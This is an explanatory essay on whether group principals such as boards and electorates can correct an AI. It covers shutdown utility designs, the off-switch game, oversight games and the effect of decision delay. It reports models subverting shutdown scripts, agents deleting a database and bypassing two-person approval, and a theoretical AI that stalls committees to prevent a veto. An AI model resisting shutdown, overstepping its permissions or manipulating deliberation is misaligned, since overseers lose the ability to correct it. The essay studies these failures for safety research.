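# Corrigibility and Collective Principals: Can a Group That Cannot Issue Specific Commands Correct an AI?

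## What corrigibility is and who gives the corrections

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification or shutdown by the people it answers to. The word has long been used for people's capacity to reform, and Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave it its technical sense in *Corrigibility* (2015). They worried that a capable enough program would have a reason to resist changes to its goal, because a program pursuing almost any goal will achieve more of it if the goal stays the same. The program has this reason even if it can tell that its makers meant to give it a different goal.

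In economics, a principal is a party on whose behalf someone else acts. Writers on AI have borrowed the term for the person or group whose instructions and corrections an AI should accept. They mostly picture one person who is present, sees the fault and says what to change. A company board, a parliament or an electorate differs in ways that may matter. Its members may take months to decide, may disagree, and may know that something is wrong without being able to say what they want instead.

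### The five conditions

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. The cauldron overflows, Mickey tells the broom to stop, and the broom goes on fetching water. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the 2015 paper also came from, used the scene to explain corrigibility in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. It serves well for going through the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for an AI with a shutdown button:

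1. The AI shuts down if someone presses the button. The broom fails here.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press. A broom that bolted the door against Mickey would break this condition.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press, so the broom does not flood the hall in order to hear the word "stop".
4. It builds helpers and successors only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too. When Mickey takes an axe to the broom, the splinters grow into new brooms, and those do not stop either.
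5. Otherwise it does its task, and the cauldron gets its water.

A looser definition in the same paper adds that the AI must not deceive or manipulate its programmers and should repair a broken safety measure, or at least report it.

The model behind the list is small. The AI acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the AI acts again. It maximises a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, made of two parts: $U_N$, the programmers' first attempt at stating the task, and $U_S$, which rewards shutting down after a press. The difficulty is how much $U_S$ should pay. Soares and colleagues prove that if it pays too little, the AI will accept a cost to make a press less likely. If it pays too much, the AI will accept a cost to bring one about, perhaps by doing harm until somebody reaches for the button. They try to balance the two by adding a term to the shutdown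 payoff,

$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1],$$

where $a_1$ is the AI's first action. The AI now expects the same utility whether or not the press comes, and it will pay nothing to change the odds.

This meets the first condition but violates others. Because the added term compensates the AI for any loss from shutdown, the AI will not use even a small amount of resources to ensure that the machines it builds respond to the button. It can also gain by rigging the button. Suppose a fair coin toss is worth 10 to the AI on heads and nothing on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. Building a small arm that presses the button on tails raises that to 10, because the AI in effect counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed.

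The 2015 paper does not give a utility function that meets all five conditions. Two later designs get further. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the AI five separate scores, with deference to the human at the top and usefulness on the task at the bottom, weighted so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in a one-round game, and that the chance of a violation is bounded over many rounds with an AI that can copy itself. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) converts nearly any goal into a corrigible one. The AI predicts the reward it would get if it could block updates without penalty, and pursues that predicted reward one step at a time, so actually blocking an update would gain it nothing.

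All of this concerns what happens once a correction has been issued. Soares and colleagues write of "the programmers", in the plural, but their model represents them only by whether the shutdown button is pressed. It leaves out any disagreement among them about whether to press it. The human in Nayebi's game chooses only between on and off. Hudson's goals allow changes "requested through designated channels", but several people who share a channel still have to agree on a request.

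### Can a team be a principal?

Harms traces the 2015 problem to a conflict of goals. An AI that wants full cauldrons has a reason to keep carrying water, and whatever makes it obedient has to compete with that reason. His proposal, Corrigibility as a Singular Target (CAST), avoids the conflict by giving the AI only the goal of keeping its principal informed, able to intervene and able to fix the AI's mistakes. The AI then fills cauldrons because the principal asks. Harms argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that ordinary obedience follows from this goal. If the principal asks for lunch, the AI can treat its failure to order lunch already as a flaw that the request corrects. He also hopes that a nearly corrigible AI would help its makers find its remaining flaws, but he calls the whole undertaking extremely dangerous and does not recommend it.

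CAST depends on the principal far more than a shutdown button does, because an AI whose whole purpose is to empower its principal needs to know at all times who that is, while an AI with a task and a button needs its principal only occasionally. When Harms set out the proposal at length in 2024, his open questions included whether a team of several people can be a principal at all, and what the AI should do if its principal contradicts itself, as a team easily might. The principal in the stories he wrote to illustrate corrigible behaviour is one man. Harms suggested that readers might sometimes think of this man as a group of operators the AI does not tell apart, which works only as long as the operators agree.

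A year later, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) laid out a programme of experiments on AIs that serve "designated human principals". It included conflicts between stakeholders and unclear authority among the attacks that such an AI should withstand, but still left team oversight and democratic governance to long-term research. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the principal could be a group, a committee or a process. Harms replied that it might even be all humans, but that this would remove the distinction between the principal and mere users. CAST relies on that distinction, which lets the AI refuse a user who wants a bioweapon because the principal would not want it built.

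"Team" covers very different kinds of principal. An individual principal is one person. A committee principal is a small body with a voting rule, such as a company's board. A population principal is a large public that acts only through votes, representatives or laws.

A group's size may matter less than its procedures, though. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee who ignores criticism, but whose employer can still end the contract. Organisations with thousands of members can dismiss employees because someone has the authority to sign a dismissal letter. The letter is a specific command because it identifies its author, its addressee and the action to take, and the addressee can obey it without guessing what the author wants. A diffuse principal is a group with no standing procedure for turning its members' views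 into such a command in the time available. In this sense, a country with a working government may be less diffuse than a committee of five that cannot raise a quorum.

### What a correction takes

A correction has five steps. Somebody notices the fault, decides it calls for a change, words the order and delivers it, and the AI obeys. Mickey completes the first four steps in about a second, and only the fifth fails.

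If a board of apprentices is in charge of the same broom, more can go wrong. They may all see the water rising, but they have to vote, and no broom could carry out a motion to "do something about the broom." If the town at the foot of the hill is in charge, even noticing the problem is hard, because people find their cellars wet on different days and may not connect the water with a broom. They then have to call a meeting, find a majority and draft the order, and the messenger who climbs the hill needs some way to show that he speaks for the town.

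Corrigibility is mostly about the fifth step, but it also affects the earlier ones. The AI may not block the order or deceive the people who are trying to notice a problem, and it should repair a broken shutdown button or at least report it. Under CAST it also has to keep its principal informed. Even then, whether anyone notices the problem, decides on a correction and orders it is up to the principal. Corrigibility, which is a disposition of the AI, should therefore be kept separate from whether the AI and its principal together make a needed correction in time, which can be called correctability.

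Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, had already moved the definition in this direction. In an appendix to this doctoral dissertation, an agent and supervisor together enable "perfect corrigibility" when the supervisor can change the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to any other policy. The same AI can therefore be perfectly corrigible with one supervisor but not with another. Turner calls the definition optimistic, since no real supervisor could install the best policy for every possible purpose, and leaves out AIs that act to avoid correction. The definition also covers only the supervisor's ability to correct the agent, so a supervisor who could rewrite the agent completely but never noticed that it needed rewriting would satisfy it.

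In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) ask what would let a user control the shutdown of an AI, such as a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. The system must be obedient, shutting down when the user asks. The user must be vigilant, asking whenever stopping is better than carrying on, given the information available. The system must also be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no harm on balance; otherwise it could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. An AI that is obedient and cautious and keeps its user vigilant has what they call shutdown instructability, and they prove that its expected effect on the user is never negative. They describe shutdown instructability as "a joint property of the agent and human", so an AI has it only relative to a particular human.

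Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to humans are logically independent, so an AI can have either one without the other. If an overseer answers "on" every time, the AI can wait for permission, tell the truth, leave the switch alone, and still do harm with the overseer's full approval. Nayebi's own design guarantees a benefit only if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. One person mainly needs attention and judgement to be vigilant, but a committee or a population also needs a procedure. Nayebi assumes in the proofs that the shutdown request arrives when it should.

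### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that a group cannot correct an AI without issuing specific commands may mean two things. The strong version is that corrigibility has no content without such commands, because the AI has nothing to obey, and an AI that would have ignored its principal looks the same as one that would have complied. The weak version is that a slow or vague principal can still correct an AI, but does so less.

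Carey and Everitt define obedience in two ways, and the strong claim is right only about the looser one. Here $H=0$ means a request to shut down and $S=0$ means that the system shuts down. The looser definition requires only that, in situations that actually come up, the system never carries on after a request: $P(S \neq 0, H=0) = 0$. If the principal never makes a request, every system passes, including those that would have refused. The stricter definition is $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$, where "do" means intervening to set the request to "stop", whether or not the principal would have made it. Two AIs under the same silent public can differ on that test. They can also differ in whether they mislead an assembly, or build successors with no off switch, while the assembly is still arguing.

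A group's silence alone, then, does not make the idea of corrigibility meaningless. A defender of the strong claim has to argue that for some groups no vote, signature or signal would count as an order, so we could not even ask how the AI would respond if one came. A population with a constitution has ways to give an order, even on a day when it decides nothing. A crowd with no agreed procedure may well have none. The AI could then obey some of its members, but it is hard to see what obeying the crowd would mean.

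Having an AI work out what people want, without orders, is a poor substitute for correcting it. Carey and Everitt treat this as a separate route to safe shutdown. In one of their examples, a chatbot manipulates its user and does the opposite of what the user then says. It still shuts down exactly when it should, because it has inferred what the user values, but the user has not corrected it.

The weak claim sounds like common sense, and Turner puts it in a form that permits some arithmetic. Suppose an AI starts out with the wrong policy, its supervisor replaces this with the best one after $t$ steps, and the AI has done nothing in the meantime that it could not undo within $k$ steps. The share of attainable value lost is then at most

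$$1 - \gamma^{\,t+k},$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the ceiling is about 10 per cent if $t+k$ is 10, and about 63 per cent if it is 100. It is only a ceiling, but Turner gives a case in which the loss reaches it.

The harm from a slow correction therefore depends on what the AI does in the meantime. If late rewards count as much as early ones ($\gamma = 1$) and the AI can undo its mistakes, the bound falls to zero and the principal can take as long as it likes. But Turner also describes a setting in which the first move permanently closes off options. Every starting policy then has the greatest possible worst-case loss, however soon after that move the correction comes, so an individual who responds quickly does no better than a group that responds slowly.

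## How delay changes what a correction can achieve

For most faults, a correction helps only if people make it within a certain time. These faults lie between those an AI can undo at any time and those that are permanent from its first move.

### The deadline for a correction

A fault is correctable if $T < W$, where $T$ is the time a correction takes and $W$ is the time until the harm is irreversible, both measured from the first recognised sign of a problem. $T$ is the sum of the decision latency, which is the time it takes to produce a binding, specific order, and the delivery time, which is the time that order then takes to reach the AI. When Mickey shouts at his broom, $T$ is about a second. The town at the foot of the hill may need a week, which is soon enough if the water is spoiling carpets but too late if it is washing away foundations.

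Both clocks start when somebody recognises the problem. A fault that runs unnoticed for a month may leave very little of $W$, or none.

Suppose an AI that does a company's purchasing develops a fault that costs 10,000 dollars an hour (the figures here are invented). The loss is 240,000 dollars after a day and 1.68 million after a week, so a principal that takes seven times as long to correct the fault loses seven times as much. Now suppose instead that the hourly loss doubles every 12 hours because each bad purchase leads to others. The hourly loss reaches 40,000 dollars after a day and about 164 million after a week, or 14 doublings. The total loss is roughly 519,000 dollars after a day and 2.8 billion after a week.

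If losing 5 million dollars would bankrupt the company, $W$ is 500 hours for the steady fault and about 59 hours for the doubling one. A board that needs a week to act can correct the steady fault after losing about 1.7 million dollars, but the doubling fault will bankrupt the company first. The board may also have trouble telling which fault has occurred, because the two losses differ by about 3 per cent in the first hour.

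Sometimes $W$ has run out before anyone knows there is a problem. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a founder's production database, the live data behind the business, during a freeze on changes. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that the founder learned of the deletion only once it was complete, so no principal could have been quick enough to prevent it. In another of their cases from 2025, Amazon's agent Kiro bypassed a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. An outage is easier to recover from than a deletion, but the approval rule was a procedure for a very small committee to give its consent in advance, and it did not stop the agent.

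Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents into twelve kinds of failure. They classed cases where nobody could intervene in time separately from cases where the intervention or the handover to a person failed. This is close to the difference between a $T$ that is too long and an AI that does not obey. They also found that what a person can stop or undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. Whoever deploys the agent decides how much that is, so the same model doing the same task may leave its principal a long or short $W$.

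*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not work against agents whose actions are consequential and irreversible. For such actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for prompts that ask a person to confirm before the agent acts, and for an undo function where feasible. An undo function lengthens $W$. A confirmation prompt prevents harm from building up while people decide, but it delays the work. To limit this delay, the paper proposes letting the agent continue with work that does not depend on the pending action.

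*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure how long their staff take to review and fix a problem after an automatic monitor correctly flags it. The agents keep working at machine speed until staff step in. The paper describes this interval as a temporary, unintended handover of control, in which a delay of even a couple of hours could have severe consequences. A burst of flags can overwhelm the reviewers and lengthen the delay just when more is going wrong. The paper adds that long review times may push companies to let AI agents intervene instead, which shortens $T$ by taking the human principal out of the decision.

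Delay also affects whether an order still fits the situation when it arrives. Computer scientists study this in delayed games, in which a controller tries to keep a system safe while seeing only its state from some number of steps ago. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes how a controller with a delay of $\delta$ steps has to play its first moves "blindly", and after that always acts on a state that is $\delta$ steps old. A human principal with a long $T$ is in a similar position. Delay is a bigger problem for a steering order, which specifies what the AI must do instead, than for a stop order, which only halts it. "Buy from the other supplier" may be a bad order by the time it arrives, because it depends on more facts still being true than "stop buying" does.

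### Why an uncertain AI waits for an answer

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI obeys any order that reaches it. Delay may also affect whether the AI has a reason to defer, and a small model from 2016 shows how.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, imagine a robot that wants only what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be positive or negative. The robot has three moves:

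- It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. The expected value is $\mathbb{E}[U]$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human who knows $U$ will allow the action if $U$ is positive and press the switch if it is negative. Waiting therefore brings $U$ or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than $U$ and never less than 0, whatever $U$ turns out to be, so on average

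$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

If the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives. The robot keeps its off switch because the human's decision provides information the robot lacks.

Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth $6 - 4 = 2$. Waiting is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, because the human blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

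The argument works only if the human's answer depends on $U$. If the human presses the switch at random, a press gives the robot no information about $U$, and waiting is worth some fraction of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, if the human gives the right answer with probability $r$, waiting is worth $10r - 4$, which is more than 2 only if $r$ is above 0.6.

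A robot also has reason to defer only if it is unsure what the human wants. A robot that is certain gains nothing from a rational human's answer and does worse if it follows a mistaken one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if the human sometimes errs, a robot will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about the human's preferences.

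### When the answer may not come

In the off-switch game, the human always answers without delay. Nayebi uses a symbol for "no reply" in a later version of the game, but it applies only when the AI has not asked. When the AI waits for an answer, the human says either "on" or "off", whereas a board that meets next Thursday can't give either answer until then.

Let the reply arrive in time only with probability $q$. In terms of the two clocks, $q$ is the chance that $T$ is shorter than the time for which the decision stays open. The value of waiting then depends on the default on silence, meaning what the AI does when it has asked and received no answer. If the AI stays idle, silence is worth 0 and waiting is worth $6q$. This beats acting at once only if $6q > 2$, which means that $q$ has to be more than one third. If silence means going ahead, an unanswered question is worth the same 2 as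 acting at once, and waiting is worth

$$6q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 4q.$$

That is above 2 for any $q$ greater than zero, so the AI always has a reason to ask. The question may protect nobody, however:

| Chance of a reply in time | Value of waiting if silence means idle | Value of waiting if silence means go ahead | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead, if silence means go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
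| 1/2 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 3.3 | 27% |
| 1/10 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 40% |

Acting at once has a value of 2 in every row and does harm 40 per cent of the time. If the AI first consults a parliament that has a one-in-ten chance of replying in time, and acts anyway when no reply comes, the chance of harm falls by 4 percentage points, to 36 per cent.

The threshold of one third also applies when the AI goes ahead on silence. If the probabilities are swapped, so that the action is good with probability 0.4, the AI would rather not take it. Waiting and staying idle on silence is then worth $4q$, which is never worse than switching off. Waiting and going ahead on silence is better than switching off only when $q$ exceeds one third. An AI loses nothing by asking a slow principal if silence leads to whatever the AI would have done by itself, but it has a reason not to ask if silence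 leads to the opposite.

Delay is more likely to stop a confident AI from deferring. If the AI thinks the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 8 and waiting for a reliable human is worth 9. If the default is to do nothing, waiting is better than acting only if $q$ is above eight ninths. The doubtful AI would still defer to a committee that answers in time four times out of five, but the confident one would not.

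A similar limit applies to a principal who always answers, but late. Suppose each step of delay multiplies the value of the outcome by $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount used earlier with Turner's bound. Waiting $t$ steps for a perfect answer is worth $6 \times 0.99^t$, which falls below 2 after 109 steps.

A principal could hurry, but hurried answers tend to be worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) mentions chess players who choose at random when they are short of time. Some loss of accuracy may still be worth accepting. In the example, waiting is worth 4 when the principal replies at once and is right four times in five. If the principal is an infallible body that replies in time only three times in ten, and the AI stays idle when it gets no reply, waiting is worth 1.8 and the AI would do better not to consult it.

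### Which designs a slow principal weakens

People want an AI to be corrigible mainly in case its probabilities are wrong. If they are right, bypassing such a body is worth 2 to the human and asking is worth only 1.8, so the principal would presumably approve of the bypass. But if the action is really good only one time in five, acting at once is worth −6, while asking and staying idle on silence cannot do worse than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a related point when they warn that an agent too confident in its own evaluations will be hard to correct. A slow principal widens the range of cases in which such an agent's estimates favor acting without asking.

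This weakness affects designs in which the AI defers because it expects to learn something. Other designs give it a different reason to defer. Nayebi's AI puts deference above usefulness on the task, whether or not the human's answer is informative. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty*, Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction strict priority over everything else the AI is asked to do. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have preferences only between courses of events of equal length, and proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely it is to be shut down earlier or later when it chooses what to do. In all three designs, $q$ does not affect whether the AI obeys an order it has received.

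Even with an obedient AI, a slow principal either lets harm accumulate until it gives the order or holds up the work while the AI waits for permission. But an obedient AI will still carry out the order when it comes, whereas an AI that deferred only to gain information may have disabled its off switch by then.

Delay gives an AI that resists correction time to prevent it. Benavoli and colleagues give a simplified account of an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which a language model was warned, partway through a series of tasks, that starting the next one would lead to its shutdown. Some models allowed the shutdown, but others, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes used the time the warning gave them to subvert the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish the tasks. A legislature that debates in public may give an AI weeks of warning, while a person at a switch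 need not give any.

An AI could avoid correction without doing anything as crude as rewriting a shutdown script. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent that regards its goal as settled, and sees no value in being corrected, has a reason to make a human veto less likely even if its goal is human welfare. Killing people would defeat that goal, but ensuring that they never get round to using their veto harms nobody. In Clark's limiting case, people formally keep their veto but can never effectively exercise it. Clark does not discuss committees, but prolonging a committee's deliberations by giving it another report to read or option to consider looks like an easy way to bring this about. It would be hard to distinguish from the conscientious briefing that a corrigible AI ought to provide.

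### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game has a single round. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated interaction between an AI and a human. At each step, an AI with a fixed policy proposes an action and either plays, which carries the action out, or asks. At the same time, the human either trusts or oversees. Asking and overseeing each carry a penalty. The human can replace the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no way to override an AI that plays, because they want to know when an AI would choose to defer without being forced.

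Their main theorem is that if the AI gains by playing where it would otherwise have asked, the human does not lose by it, provided two conditions hold. The two players' incentives must fit together in a particular way, the simplest being a shared reward, and the human must get no separate benefit from being asked more often. They also prove that, if safe ways of playing the game exist, the one that needs the least human attention is stable, meaning that neither player can save effort by changing strategy alone without giving up safety.

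The researchers first tested this on a 10-by-12 grid. A program learned the shortest way across, and then the researchers placed lava on its route. The simulated human knew only which moves avoided the lava and picked one of those at random. With training, the rate of steps into lava fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and the program and the simulated human each went from intervening about half the time to 28 per cent of the time. The second test used 144 office and household tasks that left something unclear, such as which guests should be able to open a smart lock. Language models of about 30 billion parameters played both the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones, and the model playing the human oversaw it at almost the same points.

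An AI that asks so selectively would suit a principal that can consider only a few questions a month, but the overseer in these tests was always available. Overman and Bayati have the human and the AI move simultaneously because people cannot monitor every decision in real time and so must choose whether to oversee. An absent human therefore counts as one who trusts the AI, and the proposed action goes ahead by default. On the grid, the penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for asking a question, so it would be worth asking about such a step even if the human were paying attention only once in a hundred times, though the program would still walk into the lava the other ninety-nine times.

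If the human never attends, asking has no benefit, and both players gain when the AI stops asking. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that playing is no worse for the human than an unanswered question, which may be very bad.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, changes what each side knows. The human knows what she wants, and the AI knows whether its proposal is safe. In Tong's example a warehouse robot wants to snatch an item off a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is about to give way, which the operator on the floor cannot see. The grasp is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, and she puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30 per cent. By her reckoning the grasp is worth

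$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49,$$

so she would let it go ahead even if the robot asked. The robot expects this, saves itself the cost of asking, and brings down the stack.

The problem is solved if the operator knows that the robot asks only when something is wrong. She can then infer from the question that the shelf is bad, and she stops the grasp. With a cost of 100 per question, asking is worthwhile for the team if the robot thinks the probability that this operator would want a stop is above $100/840$, or about 12 per cent.

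Tong then adds a delay, so that the operator understands a question only after the round in which the robot asks it, and oversees from the next round on. This raises the threshold from $b^*$ (the 12 per cent) to $b^*/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is again the discount per round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the threshold is about 13 per cent, a rise that hardly matters. But the grasp in the first round still goes ahead, and in the example the expected harm is 840.

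Tong considers only one round of delay. Extending the same calculation to $n$ rounds gives a threshold of $b^*/\gamma^n$. With the same figures, the threshold passes 100 per cent after 20 rounds. If the delay is longer than that, even a robot that is certain of the danger, and certain that the operator would want it to stop, does better for the team by never asking than by asking in every round until she responds.

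Tong's operator can also learn without any questions, by watching stacks fall. On a bad shelf, nine grasps in ten end in an accident that a sound shelf would never produce, so she will usually need only one grasp to identify a bad shelf. This works if the principal can survive the first accident, but if that accident is irreversible, $W$ ends when it happens and she learns about the shelf too late.

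### How much delay corrigibility allows

In these models the principal is late, but an AI could also be slow to heed its principal. It is unclear when such an AI stops being corrigible. This problem comes from an open question that Harms listed with his CAST proposal in 2024: if the principal gives one order on Monday and a contradictory one on Tuesday, why should the AI follow Tuesday's?

A corrigible AI cannot listen only to its principal as he is now. Every order takes time to arrive, so an AI that ignored all past orders would do nothing. It also cannot assume that newer orders are better informed, because people forget things and because the same assumption would let it refuse today's order on the grounds that tomorrow's will be wiser.

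Later discussion has compared the rules an AI might follow instead. Suppose Mickey has told the broom to fetch water on each of 300 mornings and now tells it to stop. A broom that always gives priority to its earliest order seems plainly incorrigible, because no later order can correct it. So does a broom that gives every order equal weight, because it will keep fetching water until he has said "stop" 301 times.

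A past-favouring broom, which gives most weight to what Mickey wanted at some earlier time, is harder to judge. If that time moves forward with the calendar, so that the broom always follows his wishes of a week ago, each correction eventually takes effect. If the time is fixed at the first morning, an order that contradicts what he wanted that morning will never take effect. A delayed broom follows the latest order, but only after a set interval. Nobody could tell it from an ordinary obedient broom if the interval were a millisecond, and nobody could correct it if the interval were a billion years.

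Corrigibility seems to require that the principal remain able to correct the AI, and so that the later of two conflicting orders eventually prevail. How long this may take is unsettled. If the AI adds a delay of its own, $d$, a fault is correctable only if $T + d < W$, so a delay that does no harm when the fault is in the carpets may make a fault in the foundations impossible to correct. Any limit in hours would therefore have to depend on $W$, which people often do not know in advance.

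The two delays also count equally in the inequality. If an assembly takes a month to decide and its AI obeys at once, that AI does as much damage as one that waits a month to obey a person who decides at once. Most people would call only the first AI corrigible, though a fault takes a month to correct in both cases.

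## The difference between a command and a guess at what people want

A town can pass a resolution ordering a particular change in its AI's behavior. Most of what a population produces is less definite, such as poll results, protests, petitions, election results and broadly worded laws. These are signals, which give information about what people want but don't specify what the AI should do.

### From a signal to an action

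Suppose an AI sets the timetable for a town's buses, and 8,000 residents sign a petition that reads "The new timetable is leaving people stranded." To act on it, the AI has to work out whether the signers speak for other residents, which of its changes they object to, what they would accept instead, and who would lose from that change. It would not have to work out any of this if the council passed a resolution that read "Run the timetable of 1 March from Monday."

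Other signals are no easier to use. A mayor who promised better buses may have won because of the schools. A poll has a definite question, but a pollster chose it, and the people who answered may not have thought about the cost.

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) divide the path from a principal's wishes to an AI's actions into three steps. The principal works out its goals and conveys them to the AI, which translates them into actions. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged. He learns that it is making politics more polarised but leaves it running. The AI serves Mark well but harms a public that gives it no orders.

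A society has trouble even working out its goals. Korinek and Balwit expect it to supply only a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes against each other and leaves other pairs unranked. If the society hasn't ranked two bus timetables against each other, the AI has to guess or use a rule that somebody gave it for such cases.

An AI that has to interpret its principal's answer also has less reason to ask. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking her first is worth 18, a gain of 8. If Rob is more confident that the booking is good for her, and the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

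Neth points out that Rob may mishear Alice, taking a yes for a no or a no for a yes. If this happens with probability $e$, asking is worth $18 - 26e$ to the doubtful Rob, who gains from asking if the error rate is below about 31 per cent. Asking is worth $40.5 - 41e$ to the confident Rob, who gains only if the error rate is below about 1.2 per cent. Alice answers the question Rob asked, but an AI that has to infer approval or disapproval from a protest march will presumably be wrong more than 1.2 per cent of the time.

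### When an AI stops needing orders

The robot in the off-switch game defers because the human's decision is evidence about what she wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that the robot loses this reason to defer as it learns what she wants, which they call the problem of fully updated deference. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that aims to give people what they want and has three theories of what that is: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples.

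1. The AI starts making blue paperclips. Its programmer shouts "no" and lunges for the off switch.
2. The AI treats the shout as evidence and drops the blue theory. It cannot tell which of the other two is right.
3. Picking one would give it an even chance of being wrong. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they want by themselves, and that may well turn out better than a coin toss.
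4. It has a further option, which is to refuse the shutdown, keep gathering evidence until it knows which theory is right, and then act on it. By the AI's own estimate, this is better than being off.
5. Once it expects no further evidence to change its mind, an order has nothing to teach it. If the order contradicts its estimate, it will put this down to human error.

The AI can foresee the last step, so it has a reason to resist shutdown before then. If it has learned what people really want, its disobedience may do little harm. But evidence only helps it choose among the theories it started with, and all of them could be wrong. For example, if its theories differ only about which colour of office supplies people want the universe filled with, evidence can't teach it that people don't want this at all.

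Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, objected that this AI must have started by assigning zero probability to every other human wish. An AI that started with a wide range of theories about what people want would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that the AI need not be certain before it stops asking. It only has to expect that more evidence would not help enough to justify gathering it, and he thinks that by then any learning rule people now know how to write down would have settled far from human values. According to Astral Codex Ten, their main disagreement is over whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct.

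A formula from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows how learning erodes the incentive to defer. Suppose the AI's belief about an action's value is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the AI's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,c,$$

where $s$ is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and $c$ is the chance that she overrides the AI's best guess. Learning shrinks $\sigma^2$. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, $c$ stays above zero, and in the end only the cost of deferring is left.

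In that game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. Clark therefore treats deference as having three conditions: the AI is uncertain, the human is reasonably rational, and the AI has no other source of information.

An AI that serves a population is unlikely to meet this condition. The town may vote on its buses once in ten years, while the AI sees every ticket and complaint. Suppose 52 per cent vote to bring back the old timetable, on a turnout of one third. An AI that treats the vote as a command brings back the old timetable, but one that treats it as evidence could sensibly conclude that most residents prefer the new timetable and that its opponents were keener to vote.

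The first AI might even run the better bus service. Clark cites a result by Milli and colleagues that an AI with a good model of an imperfectly rational person can serve her better by acting on her preferences than by following her instructions literally. But when the town wants to overrule its AI, the reason is usually that the town doubts the AI's model is good.

### When the model is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens if the model contains a mistake. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general approach behind the off-switch game, an AI learns a person's goals by observing what she does.

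Carey's AI chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the human, and a risky one, worth $2 - 52\theta$. The human knows whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. The AI starts out treating the two values as equally likely and updates on the human's recommendations. With probability 0.1, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes that the risky option is worth $2 + 52\theta$, which is either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so no recommendation can change its choice, and it carries on even if the human orders it to shut down partway along the risky path.

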